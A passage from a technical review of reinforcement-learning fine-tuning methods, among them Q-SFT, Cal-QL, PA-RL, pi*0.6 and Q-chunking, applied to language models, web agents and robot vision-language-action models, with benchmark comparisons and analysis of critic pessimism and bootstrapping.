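2. Train a second copy, p, with a weighted SFT loss. The weight on each recorded token is the target below, and the rest of the weight, up to 1, goes to all the other tokens equally.
3. When writing, multiply each token's SFT probability by a factor that grows with p.

target = r + γ · max [p(a′|s′) / β(a′|s′)]

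The method assumes that total reward never exceeds 1. Hong and colleagues prove that, except for tokens with negligible value, the estimate p(a|s) ends up between β(a|s) · Q*(s, a) and Q*(s, a), where β(a|s) is the token's share of the data and Q* is the true value under the best policy. If a token is worth 0.8 and makes up half of the data, the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If it makes up 1%, the estimate could be as low as 0.008. The method is therefore pessimistic about rare tokens, as in CQL.

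Dividing by β in the target keeps that pessimism from compounding from token to token. Without it, ten consecutive tokens, each chosen half the time in the data, could shrink a value about a thousandfold. Q-SFT has to deal with both untried actions and the scale of the values, as a robot's critic does.

Hong and colleagues trained on fixed datasets of mixed quality. They used a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters for the games and a vision-language model for ALFWorld, a simulated household.

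| Task | SFT | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average return | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle, average return | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions, average return | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld, average success over six task types | 14% | 10% | 22% |

ILQL clearly beat SFT on Wordle and Twenty Questions but did worse on most household tasks. To test the effect of pretraining, the researchers trained larger GPT-2 models on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data. Q-SFT gained more from the larger models than ILQL did. This fits their explanation, although the two methods also use different losses. All training was offline, so these results can't show whether performance would fall when online training begins.

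In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to write paths through a network of 100 nodes. They started with SFT on random walks, then continued with either policy-gradient training (the family that includes PPO and GRPO) or Q-learning. The Q-learning version used the model's raw scores for the next token as Q-values.

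With a reward only for a complete, valid path, policy-gradient training worked, but Q-learning fell to almost zero accuracy on both familiar and new pairs of nodes. Q-learning failed because its backup, with no discount and no reward before the end, makes a move to node K worth as much as the best move after it. The model can name any node next, even one with no link to K, so a move to K is worth at least as much as a move to any other intermediate node. This holds for every intermediate node, so all their values must be equal, and the critic gives valid and impossible steps between them the same value.

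Wang and colleagues fixed this by giving a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for each move along a link that doesn't exist. Q-learning then matched policy-gradient training on familiar pairs and did significantly better on new ones. It worked about as well on paths written by the SFT model as on new paths it generated itself. It also kept producing several valid routes per pair, whereas policy-gradient training without a KL penalty eventually produced only one.

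Value errors returned with bootstrapping, as expected from the features. But Cal-QL's floor would not have fixed them here, because it limits how low values can fall and doesn't separate values that are equal. The proof also assumes that the model uses only the current node and the target. A larger language model that uses the whole path could detect an earlier impossible move, so the collapse may be less complete in practice.

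### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that shops on a website or operates a phone still writes tokens, but every click leads to a screen it can't fully predict. Trials are slow, and the agent reaches the final steps only if the earlier ones succeed. A critic should therefore be more useful here than in single-turn mathematics, and skills needed late in a task may decay, as Wołczyk and colleagues observed in robots.

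The evidence on critics is encouraging but modest. Pan and colleagues found that PPO clearly beat GRPO on three multi-turn tasks but not on mathematics, as predicted. Hong and colleagues also tested WebShop, a simulated shopping site that scores purchases from 0 to 1 by how well they match an instruction. Their training data came from GPT-3.5 prompted to act as a mediocre shopper. SFT scored 0.55, an offline version of the value-based method ArCHer scored 0.57, and Q-SFT scored 0.63. With 100 test instructions, the difference between SFT and ArCHer is too small to mean much. Q-SFT's small model also only slightly beat the much larger GPT-3.5, which scored 0.60 when prompted to reason before each action.

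*Mano Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent for graphical interfaces trained in all three stages: SFT, offline reinforcement learning on complete recorded attempts, and online training in a simulated environment. The offline stage lets the agent learn from outcomes without live exploration, which is resource-intensive and can be unstable. This stage rewards individual steps and discourages large departures from the expert data.

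These choices fit the agent's features. A simulator makes trials easier to run, and step rewards address the problem that Wang and colleagues found with a single final reward. But a design that fits the prediction is weaker evidence than a comparison. To see whether offline training prevents or causes an early drop in performance, a developer would need to run the same online stage with and without the offline one, testing the agent often early in the online stage. Tests that start from saved late screens, like those in NetHack, would show whether the agent loses skills it needs late in a task.

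### Large robot models with a Cal-QL critic

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. It has the broad pretraining of a language model but acts in the physical world, so fine-tuning it with a bootstrapped critic should require the same repairs as fine-tuning smaller robot models.

Mark and colleagues' method, PA-RL, works with many kinds of policy because it never backpropagates the critic's gradients through the policy. The policy proposes several actions, and PA-RL keeps those the critic rates highest and adjusts them in small steps to raise their estimated value. It then trains the policy to imitate the adjusted actions. Most of the experiments train the critic with Cal-QL.

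The PA-RL paper applies its method to OpenVLA on the task of putting a toy vegetable on a plate. Without any demonstrations of the task, OpenVLA succeeded in 40% of 50 attempts, which took an hour to collect. The critic was then trained offline on those attempts while OpenVLA stayed frozen. After 40 minutes of online training, the success rate was 70%. These two success rates don't show whether performance fell at any point between the measurements.

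Performance did drop at first for a smaller policy on another task, which started from 10 demonstrations of placing a cup on a drying rack. It fell during the first 50 online attempts, then recovered and improved over the next 20. Overall, the policy's success rate rose from 55% to 90% online, whereas repeatedly imitating its own successful attempts left it at 50%. Mark and colleagues had collected 20 warm-up attempts beforehand and found them important. So calibration and warm-up together didn't prevent the drop on a real robot, just as warm-up alone didn't in simulation.

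The PA-RL paper also tests policies that output movements as tokens, with each joint's range divided into 128 steps. On three simulated kitchen tasks, this policy's average score rose from 28 to 90 with PA-RL and Cal-QL, compared with 38 to 71 for Cal-QL's usual continuous policy. Cal-QL can therefore work with a policy that chooses tokens, but the critic still evaluated physical movements, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would work on text.

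Chen and colleagues found a limit of Cal-QL when they fine-tuned Octo, a smaller VLA, on eight tasks with a real robot arm, such as opening a toaster and fitting a wheel to a chair, using only 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. Cal-QL alone failed every trial. Adding an imitation loss raised the average success rate to 39.4%, the same as SFT.

Online training dropped Cal-QL's term from the critic's loss, filled half of each batch with demonstrations, and kept the imitation loss at a lower weight. A person took over when the robot got stuck or was about to cause damage. Average success reached 96.3% after about 49 minutes per task, compared with 31.9% for training from scratch with human help in the same time.

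Chen and colleagues also started online training from the SFT checkpoint on two tasks. The starting success rate was similar, but the person had to intervene more often early on, which they interpret as severe forgetting. The SFT checkpoint came without a trained critic, so an untrained one may have misdirected the policy, as in PORL and in PPO without value pretraining. Human help also makes a drop in performance harder to see, because a rescued attempt can count as a success. A developer should therefore track how often the person intervenes as well as the success rate.

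The features correctly predict that old data and an anchor are used here. The regime rule favours keeping the demonstrations because they all succeed while the policy mostly fails, and the imitation loss works as an anchor. But calibration didn't produce a usable policy from so few demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also dropped pessimism at the start of online training, a step that had badly damaged CQL agents in simulation. The imitation loss and the human rescuer may have made this safe, but Chen and colleagues didn't test removing either one.

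The recipe has since spread. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which develops a learned reward for task progress, uses the recipe in its experiments on real robots. *Value as Memory* (2026) describes another system whose critic bootstraps. That system also warms up on the robot's own attempts before online training, then keeps replaying demonstrations, warm-up data and earlier attempts.

### A robot model without bootstrapping

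In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, using a critic that learns from actual outcomes, without bootstrapping. For each moment in a recorded attempt, the critic learns to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty if the attempt failed. The researchers acknowledge that an off-policy Q-function could in principle do better, but they found their simpler estimate highly reliable.

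The critic's predictions still help to judge individual actions. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. It is positive because the robot progressed faster than expected. VC-PPO similarly computes the critic's training targets and the advantages in different ways for language models.

During training, each recorded action is labeled positive if its advantage was above a threshold and negative otherwise. Corrections by a human operator are always labeled positive. The policy learns to produce both kinds of action. At test time, it gets the positive label and doesn't search for actions with high values. Training can therefore use bad attempts without the policy copying them then.

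Each round of improvement has three steps:

1. The robot collects new attempts, some with human corrections.
2. The critic trains on all the data for the task so far, starting from its pretrained version.
3. The policy does the same with the updated labels, also starting from its pretrained version.

Amin and colleagues restart from the pretrained versions because this helped to avoid drift over several rounds. A restart limits how far the policy can move from its origin, much as an anchor does, but it doesn't need action probabilities, which are hard to compute because of the way this model generates movements.

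The method more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, compared with earlier stages of training. One round often produced a large improvement. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

This robot has continuous actions, unknown physics and costly trials, yet it improved without pessimism or a calibrated Q-function. That supports the view that bootstrapping matters more than continuous control. But the method also removes the search for high-valued actions, so the result can't separate the effect of that search from the effect of bootstrapping. Training in rounds could also hide a dip in performance, since the robot acts only with the policy from the end of each round. The OpenVLA experiment in *RL's Razor*, which used REINFORCE, also showed the pattern of forgetting seen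 in language models.

### Scoring sequences of actions

Between bootstrapping after every action and waiting for the final reward, there is a middle way. *Q-chunking*, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), gives one value to a sequence of h actions, called a chunk. The robot carries out the whole chunk before it chooses again. The critic trains towards

target = r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹ · rₕ₋₁ + γʰ · max Q(next state, next chunk)

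In a 100-step task, information about the final reward needs about 100 backups to reach the start with single actions, but only 20 with chunks of five actions. Errors also have fewer chances to build up because each value passes through fewer estimates.

Summing several recorded rewards without scoring the whole chunk would be just as fast, but it would introduce a bias. Suppose the robot in a recording grasps a cup and then lifts it, while the current policy would grasp it and then drop it. An ordinary multi-step target credits the grasp with the reward for a lift that the current policy wouldn't make. A chunk critic assigns that reward to the full sequence that earned it, grasping and then lifting.

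*Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Gireesh, Ju and Wang, 2026) compared these approaches on 25 simulated manipulation tasks. FQL is an offline-to-online method for policies that can represent complex behaviour.

| Method | What the critic scores | Success before online training | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQL | One action | 37% | 58% |
| FQL with multi-step targets | One action | 27% | 57% |
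| FQL with chunks | A chunk | 38% | 86% |
| Adaptive Q-chunking | Chunks of several lengths | 62% | 96% |

The first three rows suggest that chunks help for reasons beyond faster backups, because multi-step targets alone gave no improvement. Better values are one possible reason. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that chunks also make exploration more consistent, so a robot is more likely to find a distant reward. But chunks don't guarantee an improvement. DQC, a variant that lets the critic and the policy use different chunk lengths, finished at 52%.

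Long chunks have a drawback that comes from physics. A robot moving through free space can safely commit to 16 steps. But when a peg touches a hole, a small error changes what the robot should do next, and it can't adjust in the middle of a long chunk. Gireesh and colleagues therefore let the robot choose the chunk length in each state, which reintroduced a problem with discounting. With a discount of 0.99, a future value of 0.8 counts as 0.79 after one step but 0.68 after 16, so an agent that compares the raw values always picks the shortest chunk, even when a longer one is better.

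To fix this, they subtract a separate baseline for each chunk length and then correct for the discount. Like calibration, this makes values comparable before the agent chooses between them, but it doesn't involve pessimism. In a separate offline test on 24 simulated household tasks, the method also improved GR00T N1.6, a large robot model, more than fixed-length chunks did. *CO-RFT* (2025) combines chunks with Cal-QL to fine-tune VLAs, so chunking can supplement calibration as well as replace part of it.

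A chunk that covers the whole attempt needs no bootstrapping, and language-model developers already use such chunks when they treat a complete response as one action. The drawback of long chunks on a physical robot largely disappears, because no feedback arrives while the model writes a response. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) treated responses this way in offline training in *Leftover Lunch*. They froze an SFT model and trained a small value network to predict the average reward of that model's responses to each prompt. They then discarded every recorded response that scored below the prediction and trained a new copy of the model on the rest, giving more weight to the better ones.

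On a standard dataset for helpful and harmless assistants, models trained with the method earned about the same average reward as models trained with DPO, with more stable training and more varied responses. The method needed no penalty on the values of untried responses, which is consistent with the features, because it never searches for the response with the highest estimated value. But training was unstable without a limit on how strongly each update could depend on the ratio between the new and old probabilities. An agent that works over many turns has to react to each reply, so its natural chunk is a turn rather than the whole task.
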